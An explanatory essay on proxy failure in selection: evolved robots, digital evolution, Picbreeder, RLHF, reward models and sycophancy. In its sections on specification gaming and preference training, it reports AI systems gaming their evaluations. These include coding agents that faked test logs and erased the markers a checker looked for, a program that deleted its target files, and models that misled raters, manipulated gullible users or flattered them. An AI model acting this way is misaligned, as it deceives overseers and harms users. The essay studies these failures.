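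*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule in groups of eight simulated robots that pushed food items to a white wall. One output of each robot's network decided whether it kept an item's value or shared it equally among the other seven. In the fitness formula, the researchers directly set how much fitness a robot lost by sharing ($c$) and how much the others gained ($b$). They controlled relatedness by varying the make-up of the groups. For instance, a group with seven clones of one robot and one different robot has a relatedness of about 0.75, because 42 of its 56 ordered pairs are pairs of clones.

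They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit ($c/b$) and evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots under each combination, again for 500 generations. In every case, altruism took over once relatedness exceeded $c/b$. Among unrelated robots it stayed near zero even at a ratio of 0.01, where a robot that gave up one point would have gained the rest of its group 100.

When relatedness exactly equalled $c/b$, the covariance was zero, so selection favoured neither keeping nor sharing food. On average, robots in these populations still shared about half of their food, as the random networks of the first generation had, but the populations diverged. A standardised measure of the variation between them was 0.204, against 0.018 where the rule favoured altruism and 0.015 where it opposed it. This is an experimental counterpart to the coding agents that all scored 1. A trait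 that doesn't affect the score can take almost any value, and that value can differ between runs of the same procedure.

Hamilton's rule strictly applies only when selection is weak, but it predicted the outcome for these robots even though they did not meet that condition. In one treatment, 40.4% of the mutations the researchers tried changed performance by more than a quarter. The design made prediction somewhat easier, though, because the value of a shared item never depended on what the other robots did. Waibel and colleagues point out that in nature costs and benefits often do depend on what others do, which is a main reason biologists find them hard to measure.

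Similar results come from tasks where helping involves more than a switch in the network. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes groups of ten robots that pushed tokens to a wall. A small token earned one point for the robot that pushed it. A large token took at least two robots to push and earned one point for every robot in the group. It was therefore worth ten times as much as a small token to the group, but no more to each robot that pushed it. When the arena held only large tokens, robots learned to push them together in all 20 runs. When it held both kinds, unrelated robots always specialised in small tokens, while clones mostly pushed the large ones.

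In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots foraged in pairs. They evolved to help often if their partner was always a clone, and very rarely if it was a random member of the population. The researchers then made the partner invisible to measure how often robots helped by accident. Robots that evolved with random partners had helped a visible partner even less often than this, so they were actively avoiding helping, which the rate of helping alone could not have shown.

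### What the formula leaves open

Selection can favour a behaviour that the fitness formula does not include. In another experiment that Floreano and Keller describe, real robots drove around a dark arena with simulated batteries that lasted for 50 steps of a 150-step trial. Fitness depended on how fast the wheels turned and how far the robot stayed from the walls. A black patch in one corner recharged the battery, but the formula gave no points for visiting it, and robots scored little there because it was close to the walls. Recharging still evolved, because a robot with a flat battery could not score. After 200 generations, the best robots explored widely, returned to the patch when about 10% of their charge remained, and left again immediately.

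The robot's body also affects the result. A round robot in a looping maze could drive with either side in front, and its fitness formula did not mention direction. It had six sensors on one side and two on the other, and in all three populations the best robots drove with the six in front, since robots that went the other way hit more corners. The best robots also settled at about half their top speed. When the researchers forced them to go faster, they crashed more often because their sensors updated only every 300 milliseconds.

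Changing the formula doesn't always change what evolves. In *Effects of Selection Preferences on Evolved Robot Morphologies and Behaviors*, Miras, Haasdijk and colleagues (2018) evolved the bodies and controllers of modular robots together, selecting for novelty, speed, number of limbs or combinations of these. Miras, Ferrante and Eiben (2020) recount this line of work in *Environmental influences on evolvable robots*. Selection for unusual body shapes, with no credit for movement, produced snake-like robots with one or two long limbs. The team traced this to the way their program copied and varied designs, which happened to produce such bodies more often than others. When they selected for locomotion instead, snake-like robots evolved again.

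The team also rewarded diversity of form and the growth of limbs, to test whether the snakes were the best movers or the copying process simply kept producing them. The new robots were diverse and had many limbs but moved worse, so the snake was probably a good design for flat ground, where rolling is an efficient way to travel. *Gait-learning with morphologically evolving robots generated by L-system* (2021) cites a similar result from the same robot framework, in which penalizing the snake shape led to robots that had more limbs and were much slower.

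In terms of the Price equation, copying produced the snakes in the novelty experiment, while covariance with fitness could account for those in the locomotion experiment. Someone who saw only the finished robots could not have told which criterion had selected them. Miras and colleagues also tried several other environments, but most led to the same type of robot, perhaps because simulated environments are much simpler than natural ones.

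### High scores without the intended behaviour

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures with bodies made of blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved their joints. Lehman and colleagues report that when he first tried to evolve walking, he measured fitness as a creature's average ground speed over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. He hoped for limbs or snake-like movements, but he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel further.

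A creature could score well by covering ground without being able to walk. Suppose a rigid tower ten metres tall topples over. Its centre moves about five metres sideways, which averages 0.5 metres per second over ten seconds, and selection won't favour legs until some creature with legs does better than that. Over a hundred seconds, the same fall would average a tenth as much, so the length of the trial was part of the selection criterion. Sims solved the problem by letting each creature settle before the measurement began.

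Peter Krcah, who later bred creatures for jumping, needed more than one formula. He first measured the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but a few were motionless towers, because the formula measured height rather than the gain in height he wanted. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground. A motionless tower scores zero on this measure, and some of the new creatures scored almost ten times better than before. These creatures had a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked their foot off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot into the air as they turned over. A jump lifts the whole body, but the formula measured only the block that started lowest, even if other blocks were lower once the creature was upside down.

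GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs, and its fitness is the number of tests a repaired program passes. The tests for one sorting program checked that the numbers in its output were in order. The researchers also wanted the output to contain the numbers from the input, but no test checked for this. GenProg's repair always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another project, researchers limited processor time to stop programs from running indefinitely. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, so they never finished but used no processor time while sleeping.

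In another GenProg case, fitness depended on how closely a program's output matched a target stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although their code was plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and without them the test function gave a perfect score to it and all its peers. The formula was a sound measure only if no candidate could alter the target. Unlike the falling towers, the deletion was not favoured by selection, because it raised every candidate's score equally.

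Sometimes the formula is sound but the test conditions are flawed. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to evolve networks that could learn which objects were safe to eat. They rewarded eating food, punished eating poison, and changed which objects were edible in every generation so that evolution could not build in the answer. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score perfectly by eating after poison and abstaining after food. The score counted correct choices accurately, but a network could make them without learning about the objects. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

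The fault can also lie in the simulator. Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the cables that stop aircraft on a carrier deck, with fitness improving as the forces on the plane and pilot decreased. Controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, though they would have been about as bad as possible on a real ship. They produced a force so large that its value overflowed the memory allotted to it and came out as zero.

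### What the anecdotes can show

Lehman and colleagues gathered their collection by sending a call for stories to their field's mailing lists, and they published 32 of about 90 submissions. They were looking for surprises, so a researcher whose walking robot learned to walk as intended would have had nothing to submit. Nobody counted how many fitness formulas worked as intended, so the collection shows that this kind of failure happens in many types of system, but not how often. Lehman and colleagues say that a mismatch between intended and actual selection is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises people, but this is a claim about surprises, not about experiments in general.

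The collection may also miss cases, because it can include only failures that someone noticed. Feldt became suspicious because success came too quickly, and Krcah's numbers looked excellent until he watched the creatures. A trick that raised scores by a few percent would have attracted less attention. These two biases work in opposite directions, and the collection can't show which is larger.

The controlled experiments are better evidence of frequency. They included comparison groups, and under one set of conditions deceptive signalling evolved in 20 of 20 runs. But the researchers designed these experiments to make individual and collective interests conflict, so this figure does not apply to a typical engineering project either.

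Researchers fixed many of the loopholes, for example with the settling period and the random order. In all the GenProg cases that Lehman and colleagues describe, changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviours eventually led to real repairs. They also mention small simulated creatures that drifted along by vibrating against a badly modelled ground. The researchers responded by changing the damping, the minimum body size and the time step.

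Other repairs were less successful. William Punch worked with physicists to search for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy model as the fitness function. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists ruled that out, but gave up on the collaboration when the next results broke a different physical law. Charles Ofria needed several attempts to stop digital organisms from "playing dead" during tests.

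These repairs all came after someone had seen the exploit. Roboticists can take some precautions without knowing the particular exploit in advance. Floreano and Keller list measuring fitness in several different environments, adding noise to the parts of a simulation that may be unrealistic, and regularly testing evolved controllers on real robots to correct the simulator. These make it harder to score well through a quirk of one set-up. They would not have helped with the empty list, because it passes the sorting test on any input.

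### A general account of proxy failure

Teaching to the test, inflated performance figures and addiction look a lot like Krcah's poles. Yohan John and colleagues argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*) that these are all instances of one mechanism, which they call proxy failure.

In their account, a regulator, which may be a person, an institution or a part of an organism, has a goal that it can't observe directly, so it rewards or selects agents according to a proxy. If the proxy is imperfect, the agents that do best will include some that raise the proxy without serving the goal, and using the proxy this way tends to make it a worse guide to the goal. For Sims, the goal was walking, the proxy was ground speed and the agents were the creatures. A fast creature might well have been a good walker before he selected for speed,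 but the fastest ones after selection were towers.

The account describes a tendency, and John and colleagues accept that the failure is often only partial. The evidence from evolved systems fits this, since most of the creatures selected by Krcah's first formula really jumped, even though the formula was clearly imperfect. The pressure has no effect until some mutation produces a tower. A repaired formula is usually still a proxy, so the same pressure applies to it, as Krcah found with his second formula.

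In *Behavioral proxies compete by the time courses of their rewards*, one of the commentaries published alongside the article, Ainslie (2024) objects to the article's account of addiction. John and colleagues treat addiction as a proxy failure in which a misguided reward signal leads the brain away from its goal, the organism's fitness, utility or wellbeing. Ainslie replies that natural selection is far too slow to set the goals of a person's life, so these goals have to rest on patterns of reward. Birth control, for example, can make people better off while reducing their number of children. But addictions work through the same reward process as every other choice, so if the goal consists of what is rewarding, the account gives no clear way to tell an addiction from an ordinary goal.

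Ainslie calls a proxy a hijacker if people prefer it only temporarily, and a goal is then whatever they still prefer once such temporary preferences pass. One possible cause of temporary preferences is hyperbolic discounting, in which the present value of a reward $A$ after a delay $D$ is roughly $A/(1+kD)$. If $k = 1$ per day, someone choosing between 50 now and 100 in three days values them at 50 and 25, and so prefers the smaller reward. Ten days earlier, the values would have been about 4.5 and 7.1, and the same person would have preferred the larger one. On Ainslie's view, this reversal marks the smaller reward as a hijacker.

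The objection has less force when the regulator is an engineer. Sims could say what he wanted before he saw the results, and the towers fell short of it however stable they were. Judging them a failure requires knowing what he wanted, so the objection matters more for systems in which nobody stated a goal or the only evidence of one is the behaviour that selection produced. Ainslie also notes that a proxy can become a goal in its own right, particularly if it makes a good story, as when an owner values a painting because Matisse supposedly painted it.

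### Language models as a source of mutations

GenProg and the robot experiments changed their candidates at random. Some later systems use a language model to suggest the changes, which researchers had already tried by 2022. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps a population of computer programs. It shows a language model some high-scoring programs and asks for an improvement, then runs the new program and scores it automatically. Google has applied it to mathematical problems and to its own computing infrastructure. Selection works as it did in GenProg, but the changes are no longer blind, so fewer of the new candidates are useless. The scores are most reliable in mathematics. For example, AlphaEvolve found a new method for multiplying small matrices, and anyone can use algebra to confirm that such a method is correct.

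The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, evolves coding agents that run on a language model. Each agent proposes changes to its own code. The system tests each new version on programming tasks and keeps working versions in an archive, from which it draws later parents. Scores on the tasks rose considerably during the search.

Its developers also reported that agents gamed the score. Some agents wrote fake logs of tests they had not run. The developers tried to evolve this habit away by scoring agents on how rarely a checking program caught them doing it. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the program looked for, while still inventing results. Removing the evidence counted as success, as it had with GenProg's target files. GenProg, however, had to find the deletion through random changes to code. A language model has learned from a great deal of human-written code, including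 tests and ways around them, so an edit that defeats the evaluator may be among its first suggestions.

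## People as the judges

A person can often recognise a good result without being able to define it in advance. Sims would have rejected his falling towers at a glance, although his formula scored them highly. Researchers have used human judgment both to breed images and to train language models. This closes some of the loopholes in written formulas, but selection then favours whatever people like, including results they wrongly think are good.

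### Breeding by eye

The biologist Richard Dawkins popularised the method in 1986 with his book *The Blind Watchmaker*. His program drew branching line figures, which he called biomorphs, from nine numbers that served as genes. The user picked one figure from a screen of mutated offspring, and it became the parent of the next screenful. The program had no fitness formula. According to Bullock (2006), the drawings gradually come to reflect the user's taste.

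A person can only choose among the figures that mutation supplies. Dawkins later added seven more genes, and in *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite* he calls segmentation the best example of a rare large change that opens up many new forms. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* reports that random mutation produces simple biomorphs more often than complex ones. In its simulated populations, a moderately fit shape that arose often could take over instead of a much fitter one that arose rarely. No human chose the shapes in those simulations, but a user who picks from a screen is limited in the same way.

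In *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics* (1991), Sims extended the method to plants, textures, images and animations. His image system showed about twenty pictures at a time, and the user chose one or two as parents. Users could change what they selected for from one generation to the next, which is not possible with a fixed formula.

People tire quickly, though, which keeps populations small and runs short. An automated run in one of the experiments below scored 150 images in each of 30,000 generations, or 4.5 million in total. At one second per image, a person would need 52 days without a break to score them all.

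One way round this is to share the judging among many people. *Genetic Images* (Sims, 1993) describes an installation that stored visitors' favourites so that people who came on later days could continue from them. Another way is to train a program on a person's choices and let it do most of the judging. Researchers in interactive evolution tried this long before anyone did it with language models.

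Picbreeder, a website that opened in 2008, took the first approach. Users saw 15 images, selected one or more as parents, and repeated this until they had something worth publishing. Anyone could then branch from a published image. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley counts almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users in seven years.

A small neural network draws each image by computing every pixel's colour from its position and its distance from the centre. The evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, starts with very small networks and occasionally adds neurons and connections. Picbreeder's best-known image, a skull, took 74 generations of 15 images each, so the people who bred it looked at roughly 1,100 images. Picking one image out of 15 conveys at most 3.9 bits, so if they chose one parent each time, their choices conveyed under 300 bits in total.

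### Breeding the same image twice

In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) took six images from Picbreeder and tried to evolve them again with a formula in place of the users. They kept the same algorithm, type of network and mutations. The formula compared each candidate's pixels, and the differences between neighbouring pixels, with the target's and returned a score of up to 1. A run succeeded if it passed 0.75 within 30,000 generations.

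| Target | Successful runs out of 20 | Generations: people | Generations: formula | Connections: people | Connections: formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 1 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 11 | 12 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 1 | 12 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 0 | 5 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 0 | 90 | – | 75 | – |
| Skull | 0 | 74 | – | 57 | – |

The figures for the formula are averages over successful runs. The formula was a reasonable measure of similarity. When Woolley and Stanley supplied the correct wiring for the Simple image and evolved only its five weights, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, half of them within about 135 generations.

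Woolley and Stanley attributed the failures to the intermediate steps. The skull's ancestors included images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users kept them because they were appealing, whereas a formula that rewards similarity to a skull would have rejected them. A more exact measure of similarity would have made this worse by penalising the doughnut more heavily.

The two searches differed in their success conditions as well as their judges, so comparing them doesn't show that people are better judges than formulas. Picbreeder users could choose any image that appealed to them, and the skull became a target only because somebody had already found it. Woolley and Stanley add that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch, and that users who arrive with a specific picture in mind often find the site frustrating. This suggests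 that the fixed target hurt the search more than the use of a formula as the judge, although they didn't run the experiment with people that would settle the question. Their automated search also used a population ten times larger than Picbreeder's and had no equivalent of users branching off from each other's work.

The extra connections are harder to interpret. Woolley and Stanley argue that a similarity score rewards small local improvements that each add a bit of structure, so the network becomes a patchwork. But NEAT keeps adding structure as it runs, and the successful runs for Simple and Crescent lasted hundreds or thousands of times longer than the originals, so some of the extra connections may come from run length alone. In the ten failed skull runs they show, the best networks had 22 to 29 connections, about half as many as the original, so selection by formula did not always produce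 larger networks.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Gradient descent can reproduce the Picbreeder skull image, which the formula-driven evolution failed to do. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the skull network into regular layers, replaced its weights with random ones, and trained it to match the finished image. Its output looks identical to the original. They then compared what the neurons inside the two networks compute, which is unusually easy here because each neuron's responses to all the pixels form an image.

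In the Picbreeder network, the left and right halves of the picture became symmetric in an early layer and mostly stayed that way, with separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. The halves did not become symmetric in the trained network until the output. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network opened and closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink, while every weight in the trained network distorted the picture in some meaningless way. Kumar and colleagues chose the examples that showed each network at its best, and released the full set so that others could check.

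These two networks give practically the same output for every input, so no test of their outputs would tell them apart. Unlike the dog on the sofa, which behaves differently when its owner goes out, they show their difference only when somebody alters them, for example by training them further. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained such networks on one part of an image and checked what happened to the rest. The Picbreeder networks lost substantially less of the original, as long as the change suited the way they were organised.

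It is unclear how much of this is due to human judges. Kumar and colleagues list several other possible causes. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like a face, so the order of learning was different. NEAT also starts from small networks, while gradient descent adjusted a large one all at once and had a target from the beginning. Human taste may have contributed by favouring symmetry early on, but the comparison changes all of these factors together.

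In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) isolated one factor, the network's wiring. They kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised the weights of its connections, and trained it by gradient descent. Many of the internal features came out symmetric, and the network was partly organised, though less so than the original. Some of the benefit therefore comes from the wiring, but the human judges may still be its ultimate cause, because their choices shaped the wiring too.

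Replacing only the judge is a cleaner way to test its effect. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder and had a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) choose the parents. The model had no target either. After 2,000 sessions, its images scored 0.614 for visual variety, against 0.681 for the human archive and 0.612 for random choices. For coverage of 1,824 everyday nouns, the scores were 0.087, 0.089 and 0.080, in the same order. The model made recognisable pictures nearly as often as people did, but it kept returning to the same images and published dozens of near copies.

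Prompting the model with 1,000 different personalities raised visual variety to 0.665, and the resulting archive slightly outscored the human one on a measure based on captions. But noisy patterns that nobody could interpret made up between 10% and 20% of such archives, so these measures can be gamed like any other proxy. The choice of judge therefore affects what evolves even without a target. Earle and colleagues did not set out to reproduce the internal quality of the networks, so their experiment can't show whether human judges are needed to evolve a well-organised network for the skull.

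### Comparing pairs of answers

Reinforcement learning needs far more judgments than breeding images does. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a separate network to predict people's judgments and supply the reward. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a video game, and chose the better one. They saw less than 1% of what the agent did. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

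Developers later applied the same method to language models, with written answers in place of clips. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that comparing two answers is often much easier for a person than writing an ideal one. The second network, known as a reward model, usually rests on the Bradley-Terry formula from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r$ and that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

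$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If the two rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, it is 88%.

Training infers rewards from raters' choices. Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B. The difference in reward that makes this result most likely is $\ln(73/27)$, or about 0.99. If another 73 of 100 prefer B to C, the differences add up to 1.99, and the formula predicts that 88% would prefer A to C, although nobody has compared them. For a language model, the reward model must compute the reward from features of the text so that it can also score answers no rater has seen.

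Only the differences between rewards count, so adding 5 to every reward would change nothing. The comparisons have no zero point, so they can show that one answer is better than another but not that both are bad.

The formula also treats disagreement as noise around a single scale. Some disagreement is normal. For InstructGPT, an early language model trained this way, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that their raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. But if 60 of 100 raters like a flattering answer and the other 40 firmly dislike it, the fitted difference is $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$, the same as if all 100 slightly preferred it.

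Training can turn raters' mild preference into a strong habit in the model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$ for leaving the starting model, the optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales. If the model starts out equally likely to give the flattering answer and the plain one, then with $\beta = 1$ it ends up flattering 60% of the time, in line with the raters. With $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of flattery rise by a factor of $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, and it flatters about 98% of the time.

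The same applies to any trait of an answer. Let $z = 1$ if an answer agrees with the user and $z = 0$ if it does not, and let $\lambda = 1/\beta$, which is larger when training pushes harder. Differentiating the optimum gives

$$\frac{d\bar z}{d\lambda} = \mathrm{Cov}(z, r)$$

with the covariance taken over the answers the model gives at that value of $\lambda$. This is the selection term of the Price equation again. Agreement becomes more common whenever agreeable answers have higher predicted rewards on average, even if no rater ever meant to reward agreement.

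### What raters do not see

One of the project's robots was supposed to grasp an object. OpenAI's 2017 post about the work describes how the robot instead moved its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The raters could not judge depth from a flat image. A formula that used the simulator's coordinates would have avoided this error, although it might have led to others. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth visible.

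The raters' success condition was that the clip should look like a grasp, and the easiest way to meet it happened not to involve grasping, so the failure required no deception by the hand. Like the examples from digital evolution, this is a single anecdote and doesn't show how common such failures are.

In language models, the most studied case is sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When the user questioned a correct answer and asked whether the model was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When the user hinted at a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 27%.

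"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Agreement with the user's stated beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer the rater chose. When the reward model for Claude 2 was tested on answers to common misconceptions, it scored a sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections with a helpful explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time.

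Preference training is probably not the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found some sycophancy before reinforcement learning began, and further training increased some forms but not others. People often agree with each other in the text that models learn from, so models may pick up the habit there, and raters may then strengthen it.

### Convincing the rater

A rater can easily spot agreement but may miss a wrong answer that is argued persuasively. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers about long stories and solutions to programming problems, with three to ten minutes for each. Preference training made the models better at winning approval but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the stories and 18.3 for the programs. The trained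 models selected or invented supporting evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests that raters tried.

In 2025, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll reviewed the study's code and argued that serious bugs had made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they did not find the effect. The raters still misjudged those answers, so the study remains evidence that people can miss errors of this kind in short, unaided checks, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary preference training produces them.

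Raters also differ, and a model can adapt to the differences. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users of applications such as a therapy chatbot and a booking assistant. Some users rewarded manipulation and the rest punished it. Even when only 2% rewarded it, the models learned to recognise and manipulate those users while behaving well with everybody else. In one conversation, a model encouraged a recovering addict to take a small amount of methamphetamine to get through the week.

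Selection can favour manipulation even when few users are gullible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of users are gullible. An honest answer gets a good rating from 70% of users in either group, while a manipulative one gets a good rating from 90% of the gullible users and 20% of the others. A model that manipulates everyone averages 21%, so selection works strongly against it. A model that manipulates only the gullible averages 70.4%, so selection favours it over honesty, provided that something in the conversation reveals who is gullible. A developer who watches only the average would hardly notice the 0.4-point difference.

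Williams and colleagues tried mixing in safety training and using another model to filter out manipulative conversations. Both sometimes helped, but sometimes the manipulation became subtler instead, and standard tests for sycophancy often missed it. The study's main weakness is that language models played the users, and the researchers designed some of them to be gullible. The study therefore shows what a model trained this way can learn from gullible users, but not how many real users are gullible.

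### Thumbs and votes

In April 2025 something similar happened with real users, on a very large scale. OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and began withdrawing the update within days because it was so sycophantic. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company wrote that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

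OpenAI listed several changes that may have combined to cause the sycophancy. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It didn't publish an experiment isolating the effect of the ratings, so its explanation is a diagnosis rather than a measurement.

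Before its release, the update did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests that could block a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI chose to follow the users' judgment. User approval had thus served both as a reward in training and as a reason to release the result, so the release decision had much the same blind spot as the training.

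A controlled study suggests that users would not easily have corrected this themselves. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people who gave advice on personal questions. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side about half the time.

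Cheng and colleagues had volunteers discuss conflicts with either a sycophantic model or a less agreeable one. Volunteers who got the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated its answers more highly, trusted it more, and were more inclined to use it again. A developer who trained a model on those ratings would therefore reward the sycophancy that made volunteers less willing to reconcile. The experiments measured intentions shortly after the conversation, so they don't show how people behaved later.

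Public votes also select whole models. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models, visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better one. The site uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another should beat it about 64% of the time. Developers advertise these ratings, which gives them a reason to release the version that gets the most votes.

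Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before the release of Llama 4. Even if all 27 were equally good, the highest-scoring one would on average score about two standard errors above its true level. With a standard error of 10 points, that is a lead of about 20 points over an equally good rival.

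Besides luck, such a contest selects for training on questions like its own. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on questions like the Arena's. As the share of Arena conversations in the training data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it did no better on a general knowledge test. The Arena's operators disputed several of the paper's other figures and replied that any developer may test versions before release.

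Meta advertised a rating of 1417, second place at the time, for an experimental version of Llama 4 that it described as optimised for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked around 32nd.

### Better-informed raters

Many of these failures seem to happen because raters lack information, and the white lines in the grasping experiment easily solved one of them. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, list raters' ability to recognise good performance as one of the assumptions of preference training. If raters can't do this, the natural response is to give them more help.

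There is good evidence that people judge better with help. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model to write critiques of code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model reported fewer of these nonexistent bugs than the model did alone, while catching a similar number of real ones.

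Other experiments use debate, in which two advisers argue for opposing answers in front of a judge. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they couldn't read. People got 60% right with no help and 88% right after reading a debate between two models that could quote from the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues used human debaters on the same kind of question in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. An opponent with a reason to point out errors seems to help more than extra explanation from one side.

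Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) found no benefit from giving readers one short argument for each of two answers (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*). The later studies allowed longer exchanges and hid the story from the judge, which gives the advisers more to contribute. Most of these studies measure how well people judge, not what a model learns after long training on their judgments.

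In *RLHS: Mitigating Misalignment in RLHF with Hindsight Simulation*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models that, in one setting, advised shoppers. When raters judged the advice straight after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction but made the advice less useful, because the model learned to make products sound better than they were. When raters first saw a simulation of what would happen after the purchase, the trained model gave more useful advice. The raters' tastes were the same in both cases, but the simulation gave them more information about what they were getting before they judged the advice.

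This works less well when people like what they are getting. A shopper who receives a television without the promised feature learns that the advice was bad. But a volunteer who leaves a conversation convinced that a quarrel was the other person's fault may never learn anything that changes their mind, and may rate the model just as highly a month later. Assistance can correct a mistaken belief about an answer, but a sincere preference for flattery is an error only by someone else's standard. OpenAI applied such a standard when it withdrew a model that its test users had liked.

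## Machines as the judges

Training a language model takes far more judgments than people can supply. Each main training run in *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) required scores for 61,440 answers, and these runs were small by industry standards. At a minute per answer, a person working 40 hours a week would need about half a year to judge them. Eight graphics processors finished such a run in about three hours.

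Developers therefore leave most of the judging to machines. The judge may be a reward model fitted to human choices, a language model that applies written instructions, or a program that checks the answer. People still supply the criterion, but at different points, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*. A checking program relies on a reference answer or tests that somebody attached to each task, while a reward model relies on comparisons that people made beforehand.

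### Reward models

A reward model usually starts out as a language model. Liu and colleagues describe the conversion. Developers remove the layer that predicts the next word and replace it with one that outputs a single number. Just before that layer, the network has turned the question $x$ and the answer $y$ into a long list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$, for example 4,096 of them in a model with 7 billion parameters. In the simplest version, the reward is a weighted sum of these features, $r = \eta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, and the Bradley-Terry formula becomes

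$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta\cdot(\phi_A-\phi_B)}}$$

Fitting the weights $\eta$ to the raters' choices is then a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers.

In training, the language model writes an answer, and the reward model gives the whole answer one score without seeing a reference answer. PPO, a common algorithm for updating the language model, trains another network to predict this score. PPO then makes the answer more likely if the score is higher than predicted and less likely if it is lower. GRPO replaces the network's prediction with the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt.

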